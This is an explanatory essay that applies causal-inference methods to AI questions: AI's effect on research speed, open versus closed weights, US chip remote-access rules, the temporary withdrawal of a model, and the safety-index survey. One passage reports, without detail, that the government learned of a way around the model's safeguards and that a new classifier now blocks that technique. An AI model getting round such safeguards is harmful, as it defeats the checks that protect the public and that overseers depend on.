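If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, neither gain would have happened without AI, and 80% is the right share to attribute to AI's total effect. The 44% is more useful to a government that wants to know what a limit on research compute would change. But Anthropic may have added some of the compute because its revenue was growing. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Through this loop, better models would speed up research even if no researcher used AI.

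We can also ask how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that capability depends on training compute as well as on better software. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress requires software to improve faster by a factor of:

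$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

This is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally, and only the work speeds up, the work must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because improvements get harder to find, and notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported.

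The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration and so cannot confirm this. It also holds research compute fixed. If compute grew in step with the researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli argues, a factor of 2 to 3 would be enough at the start. That is much lower than the staff's answers and compatible with Kwa's estimate from the volume of code.

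The cause of any acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, crossing it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation by AI be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which Cotra did not take part, finds it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

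Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra notes. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so a company can meet the threshold based on a forecast. Meeting it therefore does not independently confirm METR's estimate of what AI had already done.

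## Study designs that can show which way a cause runs

Without an experiment, it is easier to measure a change, such as Anthropic's acceleration, than to find its cause. Researchers in medicine and economics often have this problem, and they have developed study designs that use existing data to get closer to an experiment. Each design relies on an assumption in place of random assignment, which may be easier to defend than assuming that all treated and untreated cases are exchangeable.

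### The target trial

In 2016, Hernán and Robins proposed that researchers begin by describing the target trial, the experiment they would run if they could. A review of medical studies, *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research*, lists what the description should cover: who can take part, which treatments to compare, how to assign them, how long to follow the participants, which outcome and effect to measure, and how to estimate that effect. The researchers then explain how they will imitate each part with the data they have. The next table shows both steps for a study of whether publishing weights makes a company fall behind.

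| Part of the plan | Target trial | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Companies about to train a large model | Companies that released a model |
| Treatments | Publish the weights of every model for two years, or of none | Policies that differ from model to model |
| Assignment | A coin toss | The company's choice, often after testing the model |
| Start | The day of the coin toss | Usually the model's release date |
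| Outcome | Months behind the frontier after two years | Months behind the frontier at release |
| Estimate | Difference between the groups' averages | The same difference, adjusted for compute, funding and country |

An analyst can fix some of these departures, for example by including every company that announced a policy on weights and starting each company's data on the date of its announcement.

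The date an analysis starts from can change its result. Suppose ten companies commit to openness and four run out of money within a year. If the analyst defines an open company as one that has published weights for two years, only the six survivors count, and openness looks less financially risky than it was. Medical researchers call this immortal time bias, because no company in the group could have failed during the two years it took to qualify. Following each company from the date it announced its commitment would include the four failures.

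An observational study that imitates a randomised trial (the "target trial") can't assign treatments at random. Adjusting for confounders can help make up for this, but AI companies rarely publish the data needed to do so. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, a study of heart patients, describes the lack of random assignment as the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its imitation. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to calling the method "emulation" because the word suggests a likeness to a randomised trial that observational data can't achieve.

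### Comparing models with the same company or base model

One way to deal with unrecorded confounders is to compare only cases that share them. Let y be the score of model m from company i, and let D be 1 if the model had the treatment and 0 if not. The term a stands for everything about the company that affects all its models equally, and e for everything else. Subtracting each company's averages then removes a:

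$$y_{im} = a_i + \tau D_{im} + e_{im} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y_{im} - \bar y_i = \tau\,(D_{im} - \bar D_i) + (e_{im} - \bar e_i)$$

The analyst can estimate the effect τ without knowing what a contains. The key assumption is that a company's treated and untreated models don't differ in other ways that affect their scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 violate this assumption because they differ in compute.

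Models built on the same base model can be more alike than models from the same company. Many people fine-tune the same public models, and all models built on one base have the same pretraining data, architecture and pretraining compute. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) studied 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They hid some of the scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B and tried to reconstruct them. On average, their reconstructions were more accurate when they used only the few hundred models with that base than when they used the whole leaderboard.

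Jin and colleagues also estimated the effects of fine-tuning by comparing fine-tuned models with untuned ones and adjusting for pretraining compute. Fine-tuning appeared to raise scores by 13.9 points on a test of following instructions and 3.7 on hard mathematics, and to lower scores on MMLU-Pro by 4.4. They warn that these figures may not be causal. For example, people who wanted a model for mathematics may have preferred to start from Qwen, so the estimate for mathematics may partly reflect Qwen's strengths. Comparing models with the same base would remove that problem, but not differences in skill or effort among the people who fine-tuned them.

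### Difference-in-differences

We can compare a company's results before and after it changes a policy, but the results might have changed anyway. Difference-in-differences estimates how much they would have changed without the new policy by using similar companies that kept their policy.

| Months behind the frontier (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that closed its weights | 8 | 5 | −3 |
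| Similar companies that stayed open | 8 | 6 | −2 |

$$\text{effect} = (5 - 8) - (6 - 8) = -1$$

By this estimate, closing the company's weights shortened its lag by one month. A before-and-after comparison would have put the effect at three months.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the company's lag would have fallen by as much as the others' if it had stayed open. If the lags moved together in earlier years, the assumption is more believable, though still not proven. König and colleagues describe an AI example in which Lesci and colleagues used the design to measure how much a language model memorises. A model's loss tends to fall during training even on documents it has not seen, because the model is getting better at language in general. Memorisation is the extra fall on documents it has seen. Parallel trends are fairly plausible here, since both groups of documents go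 through the same model.

They are less plausible for companies, which choose when to change their policies. A company may close its weights because it expects its next model to be strong, as Meta perhaps did. Its lag would then have fallen faster than other companies' even if it had kept its weights open. Or a company may change its policy after an unusually weak model, when the next one would probably have been better under any policy.

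Interference can also produce a false effect. Suppose the companies that stayed open had been learning from the weights that the other company stopped publishing, and that with those weights their lag would have fallen to five months instead of six. Closing would then not have brought the company that closed any nearer to the frontier, and the estimated one-month benefit would come entirely from harm to the others.

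### Synthetic control

When no single company is similar enough to serve as a comparison, synthetic control builds one by taking a weighted average of several companies. The averaging weights are chosen to reproduce the record of the company being studied before the change. In the following invented case, that company stops releasing its model weights publicly between the third and fourth dates.

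| Months behind the frontier (invented) | Jan, year 1 | July, year 1 | Jan, year 2 | July, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that closed its weights | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Company A, open throughout | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Company B, open throughout | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Half A and half B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Neither A nor B resembles the company, but their average matches it exactly on the first three dates. On the fourth, the average is six months behind and the company is five months behind, so the estimated effect is again minus one month. This assumes that a mixture that matched the company in the past would have kept matching it.

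A long match is good evidence for this assumption, but AI companies rarely have a long record. With only three dates and many companies to choose from, an analyst can often find a mixture that matches by luck. The method doesn't work for a company that is ahead of all the others, because a weighted average of their lags can't be smaller than the smallest of them. When only one company is treated, an analyst needs tests suited to very small samples to judge whether the result is due to chance.

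### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment could not have affected. If it changes anyway, something else must be at work.

Suppose reports of harm from chatbots rise by 60% in the year after a much more capable chatbot comes out, while reports of harm from face recognition rise by 45% (both figures invented). The new chatbot cannot have made face recognition more harmful. Press attention to AI may explain much of both increases. If it and other shared causes raised both kinds of report equally, the part left for the chatbot is:

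$$\frac{1.60}{1.45} \approx 1.10$$

The estimated rise is 10% instead of 60%. But the calculation works only if the shared causes affect both outcomes equally. If journalists became interested in chatbots in particular, the face-recognition reports would not reflect that, and the 10% estimate would be too high.

Negative controls can also test the earlier estimate for the company that closed its weights. Models the company finished training before it decided to close cannot have benefited from the decision. If they were already gaining on the frontier faster than other companies' models, the later gain probably has another cause. A negative control that shows no change is less informative, since it can only detect confounders that affect the control itself.

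### The rule on remote access to chips

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes the treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a possible example, with training compute as the treatment and model capability as the outcome. The rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

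"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about six months to train a model like gpt-oss-120b, based on Epoch's estimate of its training compute.

A fixed limit like this suits a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just below a threshold with cases just above it, assuming they are alike except for the treatment. Another study by Lesci and colleagues, which König and colleagues also describe, applied the design to the vocabulary of language models. Developers give a word fragment its own entry in the vocabulary if it is common enough to pass a frequency cutoff. Fragments just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally common, so a difference in how the model handles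 them probably comes from having an entry.

For the chip rule, an analyst could compare the Chinese customers of data centres just below the limit with those of data centres just above it. But operators know the limit and can stay below it. Because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The data centres just below the limit may therefore belong to the operators that worked hardest to keep their Chinese customers, and an unusually large number of data centres there would be a warning sign. Chinese developers can also rent from several data centres, so some may use data centres on both sides of the limit.

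The rule could instead serve as an instrument, meaning something that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The hope is that the rule is the kind of outside event that Whitfill recommended, one that changes compute but not algorithms:

rule → compute → capability

The effect of compute is then the change in capability due to the rule divided by the change in compute due to the rule. Suppose the rule halves the training compute of the developers it affects, and their next models score two points lower than they otherwise would have (invented numbers). Halving compute therefore costs two points:

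$$\text{effect of one halving} = \frac{-2 \text{ points}}{1 \text{ halving}} = -2 \text{ points}$$

This is wrong if scarcity also changes algorithms:

rule → algorithms → capability

A compute shortage could push engineers to find more efficient methods. If these raised scores by one point, halving training compute would have lowered scores by three points without them, instead of two. But with less compute for experiments, engineers could also end up with worse algorithms. If that accounted for one of the two lost points, halving training compute alone would have lowered scores by only one. The scores would be the same in either case, or if the shortage didn't affect the engineers' methods at all, so they can't show which is correct.

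The instrument has other weaknesses. Chip companies and developers expected parts of the rule, so some could have bought or rented more computing power in advance. The rule also required licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and set new conditions for chip manufacturers, so some of its effects may not come through remote access. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Models released by early December 2026 are therefore more useful as a negative control than as evidence of the rule's effect.

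Morrison Foerster describes US chip controls since 2022 as meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop frontier models. If officials tighten the controls because Chinese models are catching up, the outcome affects the timing of the treatment, and the rule is not an outside event. An analyst could partly avoid this problem by comparing Chinese developers that relied heavily on foreign data centres with those that did not. If the heavy users fell further behind after February 2027, the national trend could not explain the difference, although a change in algorithms still could.

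### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to a small group of security organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that access began to return the next day.

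The withdrawal of Fable 5 could help separate the effect of capability on research speed from the effect of research speed on capability. The capability available to customers who do AI research fell suddenly and then recovered, and neither change depended on how their research was going. If Fable 5 made them faster, their work should have slowed after 12 June and sped up again in July. A steady trend cannot produce this pattern, and few confounders would come and go on the same dates.

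But customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before they lost it, so many had probably not come to depend on it. They could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, the next most capable, or turn to its competitors. The comparison therefore measures the advantage of Fable 5 over the next best model, which may be small, and not the effect of having AI at all.

A small effect would be hard to detect in such a short time. Suppose, as an invented example, that Fable 5 raises a company's code output by 5%, and that this output normally varies by about 10% from week to week. If the weeks vary independently, an average over two and a half weeks would still vary by about 6%, which is more than the effect. Research results take longer to appear than code, so they would be even less likely to show a change.

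The model was also slightly different when it came back. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had a new classifier, a program that screens its use. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that prompted the order. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, adds that the classifier may block harmless requests and that the model returned with 50% usage limits. If work did not fully recover in July, these restrictions could be the reason.

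The withdrawal is a worse test of whether capable models cause harm, because fear of harm prompted it. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Stanciuc, the company agreed to report malicious activity to the government in return for an end to the controls. Recorded misuse could therefore rise after 1 July even if actual misuse stayed the same.

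Anthropic may have the best data. If its American employees kept access to the model while their foreign colleagues lost it, the company could use difference-in-differences to compare the two groups' work before, during and after the order. Colleagues who share projects would complicate the comparison, since an American could run a task for someone without access. But the order would have determined who had access, rather than the employees or their managers.

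### Why earlier does not mean cause

Without a natural experiment, analysts often look at which change came first. This can mislead because companies act on forecasts. A company that expects demand for its models to grow will buy chips before the growth arrives:

chip purchases ← expected demand → later revenue

Purchases then rise before revenue, even if part of that revenue would have come without the extra chips.

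Series that rise together are a further problem. Analysts often handle it by comparing the changes from year to year instead of the totals.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 10 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 34 | 38 |
| Change in spending | | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Score | 100 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 124 | 132 |
| Change in score | | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

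The totals have a correlation of 0.98, while the yearly changes have a correlation of −1, because the score rose most in the years when spending rose least. But if spending takes a year to affect the score, the analyst should compare each change in spending with the next year's change in score, and that correlation is +1. The same six years of data can thus support opposite conclusions, depending on the delay the analyst assumes.

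This can happen even when the trend isn't a straight line. In 1974, the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated series that each wandered up and down at random for 50 steps. A standard significance test found a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs, when it should have found one in only about one in twenty.

Granger had earlier proposed a test of whether one series helps to predict another. The analyst predicts y from its own past values, then adds past values of x and checks whether the prediction improves by more than chance would explain. With two past values of each, the full equation is:

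$$y_t = a + b_1 y_{t-1} + b_2 y_{t-2} + c_1 x_{t-1} + c_2 x_{t-2} + e_t$$

If c₁ and c₂ are both zero, past values of x add nothing to the prediction. An analyst can run the test in both directions, for example by checking whether capability predicts later research speed and whether research speed predicts later capability.

AI data series are usually too short for this. Yearly figures from 2020 to 2026 give seven values, and the first two can serve only as past values. That leaves five values to explain with five coefficients. Such an equation generally fits perfectly whatever the data are, so the analyst can't judge whether x improved the prediction.

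Quarterly figures would give 28 values, but they would contain less information than 28 independent measurements. The best available score changes only when a company releases a better model, and some quarterly estimates just fill in the gaps between yearly ones. The test also assumes that the coefficients stay the same over the whole period, but the effect of AI on AI research has almost certainly changed since 2020, when models could do very little of the work.

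Even with a long series, the test shows only that x helps to predict y. In the chip example, purchases could predict revenue because expected demand drives both. The test can also miss an effect that happens within a single quarter, because it uses only earlier values.

### Inferring a causal order from leaderboard scores

Researchers use causal discovery to try to infer which way a cause runs from patterns in the data, without intervening or using information about timing. It needs strong assumptions about how the data arose. Jin and colleagues used it to ask whether some abilities of language models depend on others.

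They assumed that three hidden capabilities produce a model's scores on the six benchmarks. The capabilities have an order, and each one can affect those after it. Fine-tuning changes them through three independent sources of variation, one for each capability. In symbols, for models built on base model k:

$$x = Gz \qquad z = A_k z + s_k$$

Here x is the list of scores, z is the three capabilities, and s_k is the three sources. The matrix G, which turns capabilities into scores, is the same for every base model. The strengths of the effects, A_k, can differ between base models, but the order must be the same.

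Jin and colleagues inferred the causal order of capabilities from differences between base models. They first used independent component analysis, which splits the scores of each base model's descendants into sources that vary independently. The first capability in the order depends on no other capability, so it reflects a single source in every base model. They therefore looked for a weighted sum of scores that matched one source in every base model, then for a second capability that depended only on the first and on one new source, and so on. Real data never fit this exactly, so they chose the arrangement that came closest.

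They applied the method to models fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They named each capability after the benchmarks it resembled most and inferred this order:

general reasoning → instruction following → mathematics

To test the proposed causal order, researchers fine-tuned models on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, and measured their other abilities again. If the order is right, mathematics should improve and general reasoning should stay about the same.

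| Base model | Instruction following, before → after | Hard mathematics | General reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 46% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | 54% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | 61% → 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | 53% → 52% |

General reasoning hardly changed, as the inferred order predicts. Mathematics scores rose by three to five points on the Qwen models but not on Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B, although those two improved the most at following instructions. Gemma's result is weaker evidence against that order because Gemma was not among the four base models used to infer it. Llama-3-8B was one of the four, but it solves so few of the mathematics problems that a small gain might not show.

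Jin and colleagues see the results as support for the link from instruction following to mathematics, and note that the link was also stronger for Qwen in the leaderboard data. The evidence for Qwen is reasonable, but a gain in mathematics scores could come from writing answers in the required format rather than from better reasoning. A full test of direction would also improve mathematics alone and check whether instruction following stays the same. The researchers could not do this because fine-tuning on mathematics often damages other abilities.

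The choice of base models also affects the result. Jin and colleagues began with the eight most common base models, kept the five whose scores varied in a similar way, and then dropped Qwen2-7B because the other four fitted better without it. The good fit of those four is therefore partly due to selection.

When the researchers added Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first capability looked like a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills, instead of general reasoning itself. This undermines the first link in the order. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained positive for all six base models, but its estimated strength fell by more than half for the two original Llama models. The new groups had only 65 and 94 models, so some of the change may reflect small samples.

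When Jin and colleagues removed badly fine-tuned models, they found the same overall pattern, but the fit was worse and the estimated effect of instruction following on mathematics no longer had the same sign for all four base models. They also applied the method to mathematics questions at three levels of education, and it placed college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, an order they call counterintuitive.

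## Drawing conclusions from a handful of companies

Causal discovery can draw on thousands of fine-tuned models, but a claim about companies usually rests on fewer than ten. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 safety index, for example, grades nine. The institute sends each company a survey to supplement the public evidence. The five companies that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) have an average overall score of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). Every company that answered outranks every company that didn't, which is about as strong a correlation as such data ever show. The correlation alone doesn't establish that answering raises a company's grade.

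### What small numbers allow

To pass the usual 5% test, a correlation among n independent cases must exceed:

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

Here t is the cutoff from Student's t distribution, which is 2.365 for nine companies, so the correlation must exceed 0.67. If we code answering as 1 and not answering as 0, the correlation between answering and the index score is 0.78, which is above that threshold.

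Most real effects would not pass a significance test at the 5% level with so few companies. If the true correlation between two traits were 0.5, a sample of nine companies would pass only a little more than a quarter of the time, and the estimate would then be too high, at 0.67 or more. An analyst who tries 20 unrelated traits also has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes by chance.

When the rows are models, we can calculate how far their number overstates the evidence. If there are n models in total, m from each company, and the correlation between two models from the same company is ρ, the effective sample size is:

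$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 40 models from eight companies and a ρ of 0.7, the effective number of models is 40/3.8, or about 10.5. Among 40 independent models a correlation of 0.31 would pass the test, but among ten or eleven the correlation must exceed 0.6. Adding models from the same eight companies cannot raise the effective number above 8/0.7, or 11.4. The formula suits treatments that are the same for all of a company's models, such as its size. If the treatment varies within companies, comparing each company's own models can be more precise.

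### The permutation test

The 5% cutoff for a correlation assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with nine companies. A permutation test avoids the assumption. The analyst keeps the nine scores fixed, hands out five "answered" labels in every possible way, and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the real one. The number of ways is:

$$\binom{9}{5} = 126$$

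Only the real labelling gives a gap of 1.25 or more in favour of the companies that answered, so the one-sided probability is 1/126, or 0.8%. One other labelling, in which the five lowest-scoring companies answer, gives an even larger gap in the opposite direction, so an analyst who would have been equally interested in that result should report 2/126, or 1.6%. Z.ai, the lowest-scoring company that answered, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, the highest-scoring company that didn't, scored 0.87, but swapping those two scores would only double the one-sided probability.

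Random labels have no connection with the scores, so the test provides evidence against chance. The probability would be 1/126 whether answering raises grades, good grades encourage companies to answer, or a third factor drives both.

It also describes only one edition, and the earlier ones look different. The next table combines it with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and December 2025 edition.

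| Edition | Companies that answered | Their average | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Z.ai | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | 1.87 | 1.03 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | 1.83 | 0.58 |

In the first two editions, the companies that answered scored lower on average than those that did not. The split was perfect in December 2025 as well, which random labels would produce with probability 1/56. But we cannot multiply 1/56 by 1/126, because most of the companies, and most of their answers, are the same in both editions.

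### Why answering and grades might go together

The answers may give reviewers evidence that they would otherwise lack:

answering → evidence → grade

The institute thinks its survey has this effect. In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, which announced the December 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) credits participating companies with "providing critical new information". A similar project offers some support. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored companies on 100 indicators of openness about their models. They report that when companies were first asked to submit their own reports, in 2024, they revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, the companies that prepared reports scored higher than those that left the researchers to gather the facts. But that index measures transparency itself,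 so we would expect disclosure to affect its scores more than those of a safety index.

A company that takes safety seriously may be more willing to answer and also deserve better grades:

answering ← concern for safety → grade

Reverse causation is also possible, since companies may answer when they expect to do well. Answering also counts toward the score, but this probably explains only a small part of the link. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted the ten equally, raising its grade from an F to an A+ would change the overall score by only 4.3/60, or 0.07 points. In the 2024 edition, not engaging lowered a company's grade in one domain by one step, which has about the same effect on the overall score.

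The domain grades help separate the other explanations. Nearly half of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, a governance topic, and almost none are about current harms, where much of the evidence comes from outside benchmarks. If the gap arose because survey answers gave reviewers more evidence, it should be much larger in governance. Converting the letter grades to points gives a gap of 1.4 in governance and 1.2 in current harms. The current-harms grade is a negative control here, and the similar gaps suggest that most of the difference has another source, though reviewers who graded both domains may have let their impression of a company in one influence their grade in the other.

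The order of events supports the same conclusion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in all four editions, including the first, when none of them answered.

### Companies that started or stopped answering

xAI answered the first three surveys and then stopped, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. But other things changed at the same time. The panel lost two reviewers and gained one, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a former engineer. The report appeared on 11 June, eight days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so it cannot have affected the grade. If the allegation is true, however, xAI may have come to care less about safety, which could explain both the lower grade and the missing survey.

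DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it has never answered. Its score fell from 1.02 to 0.47, a slightly larger drop than xAI's. xAI's governance grade fell from a D to an F, as we might expect if the reviewers lacked its answers on whistleblowing. But the governance grades of DeepSeek and Z.ai fell by the same amount, and Z.ai did answer.

Four other companies have changed in the opposite direction. The next table compares each change in score with the average change at companies that did the same thing in both editions.

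| Company | Change | Change in its score | Average change at companies that did not switch | Apparent effect of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Started, July 2025 | +0.78 | +0.22 | +0.56 |
| Anthropic | Started, December 2025 | +0.03 | +0.27 | −0.24 |
| Google DeepMind | Started, December 2025 | +0.32 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Meta | Started, July 2026 | +0.22 | −0.17 | +0.39 |
| xAI | Stopped, July 2026 | −0.52 | −0.17 | +0.35 |

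The average effect is 0.22 points, less than a fifth of the 1.25-point gap between the groups. Four of the five estimates are positive, but five coin tosses give at least four heads 19% of the time, so even this small effect could be due to chance. Wan and colleagues' transparency index is just as noisy. Mistral and Anthropic both submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, yet Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic lost five. Meta submitted a report in both years and lost 29.

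### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Analysts can rarely rule out a hidden confounder, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the result. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, traces the method to a 1959 paper in which Cornfield and colleagues asked how closely an unknown trait would have to be tied to both smoking and lung cancer to account for the link between them.

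One approach, due to the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, builds on the permutation test. It drops the assumption that every company was equally likely to answer, and lets the odds of answering differ between companies by up to a factor Γ. In the worst case, a hidden trait gives the five highest-scoring companies Γ times the odds of the other four. If answering has no effect on scores and exactly five companies answer, the chance of a perfect split is then:

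$$P = \frac{\Gamma^5}{\Gamma^5 + 20\,\Gamma^4 + 60\,\Gamma^3 + 40\,\Gamma^2 + 5\,\Gamma}$$

The terms of the denominator count the ways in which five, four, three, two or one of the top companies could be among the five that answer. With Γ = 1, the formula gives 1/126, as before. Suppose instead that each top company had a 75% chance of answering and each of the others a 50% chance. Their odds of answering are then three to one and one to one, so Γ is 3 and the chance of a perfect split is 6.3%. With Γ = 10, it is 27%. A fairly modest difference in willingness to answer between high-scoring and low-scoring companies is therefore enough to make the result unremarkable.

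The E-value does a similar job for risk ratios. A risk ratio of 2 means that the outcome is twice as common with the treatment as without it. For a ratio RR above 1, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the E-value as the minimum strength of association that would fully account for it:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For an observed risk ratio of 2, a hidden confounder could explain the whole association if its risk ratios with the treatment and with the outcome were both 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If one were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

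In the safety index, all five companies that answered avoided a failing grade, but only one of the other four did. The risk ratio is 4, with a high E-value of 7.5. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also calculating the E-value for the confidence interval, which here runs from about 0.7 to 22 by a standard approximation. Because the interval includes 1, its E-value is 1, meaning that the data are compatible with no association even without a confounder. The paper also recommends naming likely confounders and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured ones.

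For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett proposed the robustness value in 2020. It is the share of the remaining variation, in both the treatment and the outcome, that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right) \qquad f^2 = \frac{t^2}{\text{degrees of freedom}}$$

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error. For the survey gap, t is 3.29 with seven degrees of freedom, so f² is 1.54 and the robustness value is 69%. A confounder would have to explain 69% of the variation in who answered and 69% of the remaining variation in scores to account for the whole gap. If it explained about 22% of each, the gap would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level.

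The 69% is less impressive than it looks, because a correlation in a small sample has to be large to be statistically significant. Any correlation among nine companies that just passes the 5% test has a robustness value of 58%, compared with about 6% among 1,000 independent cases. A high robustness value from a handful of companies may therefore reflect little more than the sample size.

A comparison with something measured is more informative. Among the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, those that answered in 2026 led by 1.17 points in July, but they had already led by 0.80 the previous December. Whatever produced the earlier lead could account for about two-thirds of the later one. (Some of that earlier lead could itself come from answering, since four of the five had also answered in December.)

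When each row of data is a model but the treatment is set at the company level, the usual calculation needs a correction. A confounder that is the same for all of a company's models cannot explain differences among those models, so it can bias the estimate less. Strezhnev shows that ignoring this makes a result look more fragile than it is. The correction amounts to dividing f² by the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that lies between groups, which here are companies. In a study of American counties' exposure to rising seas and their residents' views on climate policy, that share was 32%, and the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. Having few companies still makes the estimate less precise.

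None of these numbers shows whether the confounder exists. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that using them usually requires judging directly how large a bias is plausible. The numbers can also conflict, because each way of defining a confounder's strength leads to a different check (*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, 2025).

### Bounds without exchangeability

Another option is to assume nothing about the missing outcomes except that they lie on the scale. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. Index scores run from 0 to 4.3. If all nine companies had answered, the five that did would have their recorded scores, which add up to 9.15, and the other four could have had anything from 0 to 4.3 each. The average would lie between:

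$$\frac{9.15 + 4 \times 0}{9} = 1.02 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9.15 + 4 \times 4.3}{9} = 2.93$$

By the same reasoning, the average if none had answered would be between 0.26 and 2.65. The average effect of answering on these nine companies is therefore between 1.02 − 2.65 = −1.63 and 2.93 − 0.26 = 2.67.

That range is as wide as the grading scale, and it always includes zero. Any narrower range depends on assumptions, which the analyst can add one at a time. If answering never lowers a grade, the effect is at least 0. If the companies that answered would have scored at least as well on average as the others, whether both groups answered or neither did, the effect is at most the observed gap, 1.25. Together these assumptions put the effect between 0 and 1.25.

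A critic can attack either assumption. An honest answer could reveal a weakness and lower the company's grade. The assumption about which companies answer looks reasonable for 2026, but it would have been hard to defend in 2024, when only xAI and Z.ai answered.

### Weighing rival explanations against new evidence

A range from 0 to 1.25 is consistent with most of the explanations. To choose among them, an analyst needs evidence about which they make different predictions. xAI's fall helps little, because we would expect it both if the company lost points for missing answers and if it had become less careful.

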